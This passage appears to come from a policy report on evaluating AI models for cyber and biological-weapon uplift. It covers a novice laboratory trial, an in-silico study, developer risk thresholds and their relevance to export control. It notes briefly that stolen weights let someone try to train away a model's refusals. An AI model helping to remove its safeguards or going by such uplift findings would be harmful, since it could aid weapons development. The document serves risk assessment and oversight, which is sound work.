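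Which test results matter for export control depends on what leaves the country. If a model's weights are sold or stolen, the filters on the developer's servers stay behind, and whoever has the weights can try to train away the model's tendency to refuse. Tests with safeguards off are then the better guide. If a foreign customer only uses the model over the internet, officials need to know what gets past the safeguards. Defenders can use the results to reassess their own risks. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's cybersecurity centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. They can do this without knowing exactly where a threshold should lie.

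### Help with biology

A mock network can reproduce most of a cyberattack because the attack takes place on computers. To make a biological weapon, someone also has to handle cells and equipment, so a written test covers only part of the ability that governments fear.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory part. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

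Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

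The models may still have been useful. With so few completions, even 10 successes in the AI group against 5 in the other would not have been statistically significant. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, and a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

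Models of the same generation made a large difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the difference between the two groups of novices suggests that AI can supply much of the knowledge without supplying the practical skill.

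Anthropic has treated some of its models as dangerous enough to need stricter protection. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because the model had notably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's own trials. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic also treated that model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

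Anthropic's decisions are compatible with the laboratory trial. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the trial, so the trial provides no direct evidence about that model. The participants were also beginners working alone, whereas a company has to consider users who have laboratory training and lack only specialist knowledge. Finally, Hong and colleagues looked for a difference too large to be due to chance, but a company deciding whether to add safeguards may act on much weaker evidence, because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists, while missing ones could contribute to many deaths.

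An official who wanted direct evidence about a new model would need another laboratory trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues took 58 days, almost twice the longest period of government access under Executive Order 14409. They published the results almost six months later, by which time developers had released newer models.
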